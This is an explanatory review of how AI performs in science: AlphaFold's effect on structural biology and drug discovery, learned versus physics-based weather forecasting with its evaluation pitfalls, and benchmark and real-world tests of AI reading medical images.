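The total rose by about 40% between 2021 and 2025, and cryo-EM accounts for most of the rise. Crediting AlphaFold with it would be a mistake, because the number of cryo-EM structures had already more than tripled in the three years before 2021, as microscopes and software improved, and has grown more slowly in percentage terms since. The number of crystal structures has barely changed and was higher in 2020 than in any year since. New deposits, which laboratories may keep private for up to a year, reached a record of nearly 21,000 in 2025. wwPDB (2025), the international partnership that governs the archive, reports 19,118 for 2024.

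The number of deposits could have stayed steady while new work declined, if laboratories were only finishing old projects. Hill and Stein therefore checked when researchers had collected their data. Near the end of their sample, in early 2024, more than 60% of new deposits used data collected after AlphaFold's release. Papers reporting measured structures also kept appearing in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* at about the same rate as before.

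Hill and Stein found little sign overall that laboratories had moved to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. AlphaFold's average confidence for the proteins that laboratories chose to measure fell by only about one point, a small change given that confidence typically varies by more than ten points between proteins. But they cite another economist, Qian, who found a shift away from the best-predicted proteins when comparing proteins within narrow classes.

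Laboratories continue to measure structures partly because they often study proteins whose basic shape they already know. The archive holds around 250,000 entries but, by Hill and Stein's count, only about 130,000 unique protein structures. A drug company may measure one enzyme with dozens of different molecules attached, each time to answer a separate question. A prediction of the enzyme's usual shape does not make those experiments redundant.

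Hill and Stein also raise a less flattering explanation. Structural biologists have spent their careers learning to measure structures, and many have secure jobs, so some may go on measuring after it has stopped being the best use of their time. Leading journals still regularly publish their papers, which counts somewhat against this, although the reviewers and readers are often structural biologists too. The third claim that "solved" can express is that the new method can replace the old one in use. Under either explanation, that has not come true for the people who measure structures.

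### Biologists who never measured structures

Most biologists look up protein structures rather than measure them, and for the great majority of proteins there used to be none to find. The *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, which the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) runs with DeepMind, offered more than 260 million predictions in September 2026. The Protein Data Bank held 260,724 measured entries on 1 October, according to RCSB PDB (2026), or about one for every thousand predictions.

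The database has also grown beyond single proteins. DeepMind at first left out viral proteins for safety reasons. The September 2026 update gathers viral predictions in one place and adds several thousand predicted pairs of viral proteins, from a project covering the proteins of 2,812 viruses. The project kept only pairs with high confidence scores, which is sensible but doesn't replace measuring the structures experimentally.

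In November 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said that more than 200,000 papers had incorporated elements of AlphaFold2 in their methods. That figure is consistent with the estimate of 218,000 in *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study from the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that evaluates innovation policy. The study traced citations to three core AlphaFold papers. About 41,000 papers cited at least one of these directly, and 68% of those, or roughly 28,000, did so for their methods. Most of the 218,000 must therefore have cited AlphaFold only indirectly, by citing another paper that cited it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson caution that counting citations probably overstates day-to-day use.

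A smaller comparison suggests that people with practical aims use the AlphaFold database. According to a summary by ATTRACT, a European innovation programme, researchers matched 659 papers citing only the database with 659 citing only the original AlphaFold paper. The database group dealt more often with drug discovery and how diseases work, while the other group dealt more often with algorithms.

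### Did AlphaFold increase research?

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also tried to estimate AlphaFold2's effect on the researchers who used it. They compared researchers whose work built on AlphaFold2 with structural biologists who had similar earlier careers but had used neither AlphaFold2 nor other recent breakthroughs. As a check, they made the same comparison for users of other breakthroughs, such as rival prediction programs. AlphaFold2's users submitted 45% to 49% more measured structures than the matched biologists, but published only 2.5% more papers. The difference in structures was larger than for users of any of the other breakthroughs.

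Google DeepMind paid for the work. The lab says on its page *Impacts of AI in Science* that it kept full control of the method, analysis and report. DeepMind describes the study as independent and says that it "suggests" users see an increase of over 40%. The report is more careful, saying that strict causal links cannot be established without an experiment, because researchers with more money or different priorities may have been more likely to adopt AlphaFold2.

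A good part of the 45% gap in output probably comes from differences between the people who adopted AlphaFold and those who did not. Hill and Stein cite work by the economist Yu, who found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. Hill and Stein also found that the overall rate at which structures were added to the archive barely changed. If future users had been producing 30% of all structures and AlphaFold had raised their output by 45%, the total would have risen by 13.5%, unless other laboratories cut back.

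Hill and Stein compared proteins rather than people. Some proteins already had a measured structure in July 2021, so biologists learned little from a prediction. For the others, the prediction was often the first structure anyone had seen. If AlphaFold helped, research on the second group should have grown faster. Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, using a database whose curators link each protein to papers about it, and left out papers that reported structures.

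Proteins with a measured structure had attracted at least nine times as many papers each, so comparing the number of added papers would make little sense. Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead:

effect = (papers after ÷ papers before, unsolved proteins) ÷ (papers after ÷ papers before, solved proteins) − 1

Over the whole period after the release, the effect was between 16% and 25%, depending on how papers about several proteins were counted. By 2024 it had reached 35% to 40%. The two groups had been growing at similar rates before 2021, which makes it more plausible that they would have kept doing so without AlphaFold.

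One of the papers behind these numbers came from the laboratory of Andrea Pauli, a biochemist who studies how sperm and egg join. Her team knew that fertilisation in zebrafish requires Bouncer, a protein on the egg's surface, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted a structure for Tmem81, a protein with no measured structure and no known role in reproduction. The prediction led the team to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and their experiments supported the idea.

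This result calls for caution because it compares papers on unsolved proteins with papers on solved ones, so it can't separate new research from research that moved. If papers on unsolved proteins rise from 100 to 120 and papers on solved proteins stay at 1,000, the effect is 20%. It is also 20% if papers on unsolved proteins stay at 100 while papers on solved ones fall from 1,000 to 833, even though biologists are then doing less research in total.

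By 2024, only about 2% of the papers cited any of the core AlphaFold papers. The rate was about 50% higher for unsolved proteins than for solved ones, which fits Hill and Stein's explanation. But the overall rate is far too low to account for a rise of 35% or more unless most users don't cite AlphaFold. That is quite possible for a free database that people use as a routine reference, but other causes could also have contributed to the rise.

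Even so, laboratories' use of predicted structures is the best evidence that AlphaFold solved a problem for some biologists. Those who needed a rough idea of a protein's shape but couldn't measure it can now usually get one.

### From a structure to a medicine

Andrei Lupas, a CASP assessor in 2020, said AlphaFold2 "will change medicine". Hill and Stein looked for early signs of this in ChEMBL, a public database of experiments that test whether small molecules act on particular proteins, a step near the start of drug development. They found no increase in these experiments for proteins that had gained their first structure.

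The estimate is very uncertain. Only about 1% of the proteins had any such experiment on record, and drug companies keep much of their work private. But the development of saquinavir, the first approved drug of its type against HIV, shows why a structure alone might not be enough:

1. Biologists found a target. They showed that HIV cannot make infectious copies of itself without an enzyme called HIV-1 protease, so blocking the enzyme might stop the virus.
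2. Chemists looked for a molecule that binds to the target. Laboratories had published the enzyme's structure in 1989, and its binding site has a well-defined shape, so chemists could design molecules to fit.
3. Researchers tested how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes the drug, and whether it is poisonous. Much of this work uses animals.
4. Clinical trials tested whether the drug was safe and effective in people. American regulators approved it in 1995.

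The structure helped a great deal with the second step and somewhat with the first, but it could not show whether the drug would poison the liver or help patients. Six years from structure to approval was exceptionally fast, because regulators had shortened their reviews during the AIDS epidemic. The usual time is 10 to 15 years. A prediction that saves the one year a laboratory would have spent on the structure shortens a 12-year project only to 11 years.

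For most of the newly predicted proteins, it seems that researchers have not taken the first step towards a drug, which is to link the protein to a disease. Laboratories are unlikely to have already measured all the proteins worth targeting, because an American research programme set up to study neglected drug targets estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs act on only about 15% of these. Biologists know little about many of the others, including whether they play any part in a disease. However, Hill and Stein found that research linking newly predicted proteins to disease had risen markedly by 2024, so drug projects may follow later.

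In April 2026, they considered it too early to expect medicines that owe their existence to these structures to be on the market or even in clinical trials. The compounds that chemists found with Boltz-2 against the enzyme CDK2 are an example of the second step, and have yet to be tested in animals and humans. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson report a more hopeful sign, that papers linked to AlphaFold2 were about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles. But the researchers and laboratories that used AlphaFold2 saw no such increase across all their work, and a citation in a clinical article does not necessarily mean that the research led to a treatment.

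### A contest on whether antibodies make usable drugs

An antibody that binds its target well can still fail as a drug. It may clump in the vial, fall apart when warm, or stick to the wrong molecules in the body. Drug developers call the absence of such faults developability, and they normally assess it by making the antibody and testing it.

*Ginkgo Datapoints Antibody Developability Competition outcomes*, by van Niekerk, Moller and colleagues, describes a blind contest that the company Ginkgo Datapoints ran from September to November 2025 to see how well programs could predict laboratory measurements of antibodies. The 113 teams could train on public measurements of 246 antibodies that had reached clinical use or trials, then had to predict results for 80 others that the organisers held back. The reference answers were measurements of five properties, all made on the same equipment: how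 strongly the antibody repels water, how much heat it withstands, how readily it sticks to itself, how much of it cells produce, and whether it binds to things it should not.

Performance was limited, as the paper's title says. Teams could estimate their accuracy beforehand by hiding part of the public data from their programs and then predicting it. Those estimates were consistently higher than the scores on the 80 new antibodies, so the programs had partly learned quirks of the public set.

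Van Niekerk and colleagues blame the data, which they say are too few and too inconsistent between laboratories. The antibody teams had 246 examples, while DeepMind could train AlphaFold2 on half a century of measurements that laboratories had shared in a common archive.

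## Weather forecasting

Weather researchers have far more data than antibody researchers. Their records cover the whole planet for decades, and they can test their forecasts against new weather every day. Neural networks trained on those records now beat physics-based forecasts on most measures, including the accuracy of predicted hurricane paths. Weather services still run both kinds of model, and the networks depend on the physics-based model for their training data and usually for their starting conditions.

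### Physics-based and learned models

A physics-based forecast begins with an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes this estimate by data assimilation, which combines observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short forecast made earlier (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The result, called an analysis, gives the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in every cell of a three-dimensional grid. A supercomputer then uses the equations of motion and heat to calculate what these values will be a few minutes later, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the day of interest. Approximate formulas represent anything smaller than a cell, such as a single cloud.

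A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. Most developers train theirs on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF made it by running one version of its physics model over past decades and repeatedly correcting it with the observations of the time. During training, the network receives the weather at one moment and predicts the weather six or 12 hours later, and a program adjusts the network to reduce the error. To forecast further ahead, the network uses its own output as the next input, so a ten-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 40 rounds.

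### GraphCast and GenCast

Early researchers in this area used different data and scores, which made their results hard to compare. *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) provided a common set of ERA5 data, simple error measures, and baseline scores from physics models and basic statistics. Its successor, *WeatherBench 2* (2023), scores forecasts one to 14 days ahead with measures that weather centres already used. The team came from Google and ECMWF, so developers of the leading learned models and of the leading physics model both helped create the test.

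Google DeepMind produced the best-known early results, with the models that *GraphCast* (2022) and *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) introduced.

| | GraphCast | GenCast |
|---|---|---|
| Type of forecast | One forecast | Many possible forecasts |
| Physics-based rival | HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast | ECMWF's set of 50 forecasts |
| Range | 10 days | 15 days |
| Computing time | Under a minute | 8 minutes |
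| Targets | 1,380 | 1,320 |
| Share of targets won | 90% | 97.4% |

A target is one combination of a variable, a height and a forecast range, such as the temperature 5 km up in three days' time. A model that does well at 5 km on day three will probably also do well at 6 km on day four, so 1,320 targets amount to far fewer than 1,320 separate tests. The share of targets won also doesn't show how large each win was. According to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), GenCast's developers scored it against ERA5 but scored ECMWF's forecasts against ECMWF's own analyses. Using different references is common practice, since each model resembles the data it started from, but it makes small differences in score hard to interpret.

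### Why average squared error misleads

GraphCast and similar models learned by minimising average squared error, which is also a standard way to score forecasts.

| Forecast | Cell A | Cell B | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right amount, wrong cell | 10 mm | 0 mm | 100 |
| Half in each cell | 5 mm | 5 mm | 25 |
| No rain | 0 mm | 0 mm | 50 |

The first forecast is probably the most useful to someone who has to prepare the drains in both cells for a downpour, but it gets the worst score. A forecast of no rain scores better, and a forecast of light rain everywhere scores best, even though that is not what happened.

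The reason is general. If y is the uncertain outcome and f the forecast, the expected squared error is

Var(y) + (E[y] − f)²

A forecaster can only change the second term, which is zero when the forecast equals the average of all possible outcomes. If the rain is equally likely to fall in either cell, that average is 5 mm in each. A network trained on squared error therefore learns to blur its forecasts, especially at longer ranges, where more outcomes are possible.

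Weather centres deal with this uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions. Like AlphaFold3, GenCast refines random noise into a plausible result, so it produces different forecasts by starting from different noise.

A common score for ensembles is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If X and X′ are two members drawn at random from the ensemble and y is what happened, then

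CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Lower scores are better. The first term is the members' average distance from the outcome, and the second, which is subtracted, rewards spread. In the rain example, suppose half the members put 10 mm in cell A and the other half put it in cell B. In each cell the first term is 5 and the second is 2.5, so the score is 2.5. For a single forecast the CRPS is the absolute error, which averages 5 for the light-rain forecast, and no other single forecast has a lower expected error. The ensemble therefore scores better without blurring the rain in any of its members.

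One weakness of the CRPS is that it scores each cell separately. An ensemble in which half the members had rain in both cells and half had none would also score 2.5, although it would be wrong about the total. GenCast's successor, FGN, was trained to minimise the CRPS at individual locations, which did not directly reward realistic combinations of values. After correcting for errors in each variable separately, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless found that strong winds and low pressure occurred together in FGN's cyclones much as they do in ECMWF's analyses.

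### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Record-breaking weather is so rare that it hardly affects an average score. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first released in August 2025) evaluates forecasts of it separately. The study covers every case in 2018 and 2020 in which the weather in a grid cell broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can account for many of them.

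On all the 2020 data, GraphCast and another learned model, Fuxi, mostly beat HRES on temperature, and all the learned models beat it on wind. But on record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast range. The learned models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

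Testing only on cases where a record occurred can favour a model that forecasts records too often. Zhang's team therefore repeated the test on cases where the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison was unfair. The learned models were trained to minimize squared error, so they forecast an average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one outcome. Wessel's team instead compared ensembles with ensembles on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. The percentages in the middle column are improvements in the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a stated probability.

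| Ensemble | Improvement over ECMWF's ensemble in predicting heat records, 3 days ahead | Heat records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|
| FGN | 24% | 9–17% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| ECMWF, with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| ECMWF, uncorrected | – | 39–45% |

During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London was higher than any of the 50 members of ECMWF's ensemble had forecast just 12 hours earlier. The learned ensembles still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near what was observed.

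Zhang's team found that learned models forecast too few records and that HRES had smaller errors when records occurred. Averaging explains only the first finding. Suppose a certain kind of day has a 10% chance of 40 °C and a 90% chance of 30 °C. A model trained on squared error forecasts 31 °C every time, so it never forecasts the extreme. A model that simulates one outcome at random forecasts 40 °C on a tenth of such days. Yet on the days that reach 40 °C, the first model's squared error is 81 and the second's averages 90. HRES must therefore have had another advantage, such as its finer grid or its resemblance to the analyses used to score it. Wessel's team found HRES above the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of heat records, whereas a randomly chosen outcome would be above it roughly half the time.

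Single forecasts from learned models may still contain more information about extremes than their raw values suggest. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converts each model's forecasts into probabilities, based on what happened when the model made similar forecasts. After conversion, GraphCast and Fuxi were the most informative in most settings, including at record thresholds. The conversion uses the same data as the test, so the result is the best a forecaster could achieve.

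The choice of reference data affects the ranking too. In 2022 ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat and ECMWF's analyses contained 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. When scored against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost much of their lead, and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble predicted records better in some comparisons. Wessel's team then checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where FGN beat ECMWF's ensemble by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half. But about half of the stations' heat records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's, so either type of ensemble would often have given no warning of a local record.

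### A model that had never seen a strong cyclone

Zhang and Wessel both had to use the weather records as they were. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, controlled a model's training data. They trained FourCastNet, an earlier learned model, on data that excluded every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. For comparison, they trained other versions on the full data and on data with a random quarter removed. They trained each version five times from different random starting values and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

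The version trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones, but it could not forecast the strong storms' intensity. Pressure in the real storms fell below 970 hectopascals, while its forecasts barely went below 980. When it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. This is a severe case of distribution shift that the usual scores would not have shown.

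Two other versions were trained without strong tropical cyclones from just one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. Each forecast Category 5 storms in its missing region much better than the version trained without strong tropical cyclones from any region, so the model could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help, probably because those storms draw their energy from a different process.

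Sun's team expects other learned models to behave similarly, but tested only one. Models in use have Category 5 storms in their training data, so the result mainly concerns storms stronger than any on record. Learned models may also predict unusual paths poorly. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, one of the models in Zhang's study, predicted typhoon tracks better than physics models overall but worse on rare sudden turns.

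### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

The US National Hurricane Center first used machine-learning models in its daily work in 2025, a season with three Category 5 hurricanes in the Atlantic. According to the center's official results, published in Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues' *Forecast Verification Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted Atlantic storm tracks slightly better than the center's own forecasters up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it was more accurate than the forecasters and every combination of other models they used from two to five days ahead. The main American physics model was among the least accurate for Atlantic tracks.

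In the Atlantic, Google's model predicted wind strength about as well as the forecasters did. In the eastern Pacific, it fell behind regional physics models built for hurricanes on forecasts more than two days ahead. The forecasters could consult Google's model, so their results partly reflect its predictions. They also predicted rapid strengthening better than the available models in the 2023 to 2025 seasons, although Google's model existed only for the last one.

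Chalumeau's team, which includes researchers at the insurer AXA, tested FGN on 41 storms from 2025. For about 90% of them, FGN assigned a higher probability to the cyclone's actual location than ECMWF's ensemble did. But FGN's strongest winds were too weak, and ECMWF's were closer to the reference. Cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the grid in global simulations, so this kind of error barely affects a global average. Even scores calculated only around cyclones can fail to reflect it. GenCast beat another learned model, FourCastNet 3, on these local scores but underestimated peak winds by more.

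The hurricane center's better results for wind strength may come partly from how it adjusts forecasts that arrive late. It shifts them to match the storm's latest observed position and strength, which would correct some of a steady underestimate. That can't be the whole explanation, because the center does the same with forecasts from ECMWF's physics model, which still had little or no skill at predicting wind strength.

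In August 2026 Google made its cyclone model openly available. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says that the model can give an extra day of warning. In October Hurricane Isaias hit Destin, Florida. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that Google's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead. The European and American physics ensembles placed the storm too far west and at least 24 hours late. The learned ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service also predicted Isaias's track much more accurately than their physics-based counterparts.

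Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026 (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026), so it is weak evidence by itself. But the eastern Pacific had ten hurricanes, and in preliminary figures that Lowry published in mid-October, Google's model was more accurate than the official track forecasts in both oceans. Two seasons of real-time results are strong evidence that learned models predict hurricane tracks better than the physics models now in use. The evidence on wind strength is more mixed, and neither season establishes how well the models would forecast a storm more extreme than any on record.

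### Learned models in operation

ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, became fully operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). That version produced one forecast at a time. Its developers had substantially improved its rain forecasts by adding limits that keep some outputs physically possible. An ensemble of 51 forecasts followed on 1 July 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that the ensemble beat leading physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including surface temperature, but runs on a coarser grid.

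ECMWF runs its physics model alongside its AI model and is still developing both. It upgraded the two together on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). The changes to the physics model included better forecasts of sudden, heavy local rain, and ECMWF plans further versions.

The US weather agency, NOAA, introduced three forecasting systems in December 2025. The first is a machine-learning version of its global physics model. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an adaptation of a Google DeepMind model. The system produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3% of the computing the physics model needs, though TechSpot points out that this excludes the computing used for training. The second is a machine-learning ensemble of 31 forecasts, which stays accurate for 18 to 24 hours longer than the physics ensemble.

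The third combines the learned and physics ensembles into one with 62 members. It consistently beat both ensembles in initial tests, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). Some of the gain may come from having twice as many members. But if the physics forecasts added nothing to the learned ones, mixing in 31 less accurate forecasts would probably have made the result worse. This is a practical reason to keep funding the physics model.

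Neither service has switched off its physics model. What has changed is which forecast people consult first for some purposes, such as hurricane tracks. The learned models also still depend on physics models in two ways:

- Training data. ECMWF trained the current AIFS ensemble on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022, then on its own analyses from 2018 to 2024. A physics model helped to produce both. When ECMWF changes the physics model, the learned one may have few examples from the new version, and ECMWF gives this as the likely cause of a weakness in AIFS related to winter sea ice.
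- Starting conditions. Each forecast begins from an analysis, which includes a short physics-based forecast.

ECMWF is working on removing the second dependence. In November 2026 it described a real-time trial of a system that forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis. It is also extending the range of its learned forecasts, and its *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), published on 4 December, describes experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead. By late 2026, a learned model could replace the physics model for many individual forecasts, but the services still needed the physics model to run their learned systems.

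### Checking forecasts every day

Most of the studies above tested models on past weather. Developers can keep a test year out of the training data, but they may still know its results when they choose between versions of a model. A forecast issued today avoids this problem because nobody yet knows what the weather will be.

Daily forecasting also provides far more cases than an occasional contest such as CASP, which had 54 single-protein units in 2024. The hurricane center issued 538 forecasts in 2025 for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, each covering up to five days, and global models forecast new weather in every grid cell several times a day. Many of these cases are related, since consecutive forecasts often concern the same storm, but they cover more seasons and situations than an occasional contest could.

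The National Hurricane Center's public *Forecast Verification* lists individual forecast errors since 1970, and ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) marks two decades of a public archive in which researchers can compare ensembles from weather centres around the world. A weather service can therefore run the old and new models on the same storms and compare them before relying on the new one. The hurricane center did this in 2025. According to the National Weather Service, it first tested the learned models with its partners, and forecasters began using them as guidance during the season as they gained experience.

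The center also has a way to allow for hard years, which CASP lacks when its targets change. It compares its errors with those of a simple baseline that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and past averages:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

Suppose the baseline's average error in wind speed rises from 20 to 36 knots in a difficult year, and the forecasters' error rises from 12 to 17. Their skill rises from 40% to 53% even though their forecasts are less accurate. Similarly, in the Atlantic in 2025, forecasters' errors in wind speed were 40% to 50% above the five-year average at longer ranges, but the baseline's errors rose by up to 90%, so skill stayed near its record high.

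Daily checks are less useful for rare events, because a service may collect thousands of ordinary forecasts before it sees one storm of a kind missing from the training data. Researchers can test in advance how a model handles such storms by withholding them from its training data, as Sun's team did.

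## Reading medical images

A weather service learns within days whether a forecast was right, but a radiologist who passes a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) as normal may not learn for two years that she missed a tumour. If she finds one, she often cannot tell whether it would ever have harmed the patient. Many tests of AI on medical images have therefore only compared a program with radiologists on a fixed set of images. Programs have matched radiologists in such tests since at least 2017, but good evidence from actual patients came much later. The strongest comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where radiologists worked with a program.

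### CheXNet

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) described a neural network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They trained it on most of a public collection of 112,120 X-rays, which software had labelled by searching radiologists' written reports for 14 diseases.

Four Stanford radiologists each labelled the same 420 X-rays. The team scored each of the five readers (the four radiologists and CheXNet) against each of the other four and averaged the results, without checking which patients had pneumonia. The score, F1, uses the same formula as CASP's interface score for protein complexes, with pneumonia labels in place of contacts.

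CheXNet had an F1 score of 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, though the best of them scored 0.442. These scores are all low. If two readers each diagnosed pneumonia on 50 X-rays, an F1 of 0.387 would mean they agreed on only about 19. A program can do well on a test of agreement between readers by giving typical diagnoses, even if they are wrong, because a typical reader agrees with each individual more often than the individuals agree with each other.

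The radiologists also had less information than usual. They saw only the front view and knew nothing about the patient. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite a finding that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view.

### The DREAM mammography challenge

A 2016–2017 contest in DREAM, a series of open challenges in biomedicine, used a better reference answer, which was whether a biopsy confirmed breast cancer within a year of the mammogram. The contest drew 126 teams. Schaffter, Buist and colleagues (2020) report the results in *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*.

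The teams never saw the contest's images. They sent their programs to a secure computer system, which trained and tested them on 144,231 examinations from Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health provider. Each team could have at most nine entries scored on the public leaderboard, which limited how far it could tune a program to the test. The organisers kept 30% of the data for the final ranking, which 31 teams entered. They then ran the best 20 programs on 166,578 examinations from Sweden that had not been used in training.

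Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Changing a program's threshold can raise one while lowering the other. The organisers therefore set each program to catch the same share of cancers as the radiologists had, then compared specificity.

| | Specificity, American data | Specificity, Swedish data |
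|---|---|---|
| Best single program | 66.3% | 88% |
| Eight programs combined | 76.1% | 92.5% |
| One radiologist | 90.5% | 96.7% |
| Eight programs and one radiologist | 92% | 98.5% |

Among 1,000 American women without cancer, the best program would have recalled 337 for more tests, while the radiologists recalled 95. Combining the eight programs with the radiologists' decisions would have lowered the number recalled to about 80. Schaffter and colleagues estimate that this could spare more than half a million American women an unnecessary follow-up each year.

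In Sweden two radiologists read each mammogram and settle difficult cases together. Their joint decisions had a specificity of 98.5%, and adding the eight programs did not improve it. Adding either the programs or a second radiologist to a single radiologist raised specificity from 96.7% to 98.5%, but the second radiologist also raised sensitivity from 77.1% to 83.9%. Schaffter and colleagues think the programs might have helped more if the team had fitted the combination to joint decisions instead of one radiologist's decisions.

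The combination was a formula applied to old records. No radiologist saw a program's output, so the contest did not test how radiologists would react to it. This gap mattered because an earlier generation of detection software, developed from 1998 onward, had not made radiologists more accurate.

### Moving a program to another hospital

The DREAM programs ranked almost identically on the American and Swedish data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) got less encouraging results in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They rebuilt CheXNet and tested it across hospitals, using X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

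The measure of accuracy was AUC, the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Training data | New patients, same source | The other of the two hospitals | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
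| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The score of 0.931 may partly reflect differences between the hospitals, rather than the benefit of larger and more varied training data. When Zech's team tested the same program on each hospital separately, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so in the pooled data most patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most without it came from the NIH. Given one patient of each kind, a program could usually rank them correctly by recognising the hospital. A rule that used only the hospital scored 0.861.

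A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two sources. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

Zech's team then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the program scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score at those hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Someone who saw only the scores from the two original hospitals would have chosen the program that did worse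 in Indiana.

Training and testing a network in one hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from differences in labeling. Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the one used for the others.

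### Covid-19 models

During the pandemic, researchers built many models to diagnose Covid-19 from chest images or predict how ill a patient would become. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) found 319 papers from the first nine months of 2020 that described such models, but only 61 (62 in the journal version) documented their methods well enough for a detailed review. They judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

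The reported scores did not show this. Accuracy on X-rays typically ranged from 88% to 99%. But 47 of the 61 papers tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. Another 13 claimed to use outside data, but in one of those the test data inadvertently included training images. Some papers compared adults who had Covid-19 with children who did not, so a program could have scored well by telling adults from children. Others relied on public collections that anyone could contribute to, so nobody could confirm the diagnoses.

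This judgment was about the evidence, and a badly tested program may still work. However, a later experiment suggests that most did not work well. *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning* reproduced the very high scores when training and test images came from the same collection. When they came from different collections, scores were much lower and most models did worse than radiologists. A model that had also learned from radiologists' annotations came much closer to the radiologists' performance.

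### High scores without the image

Newer systems accept an image and a question in ordinary language. ReXVQA, the largest benchmark of this kind for chest X-rays, has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the benchmark's public questions and answers, without the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, the model beat all the leading image-reading models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

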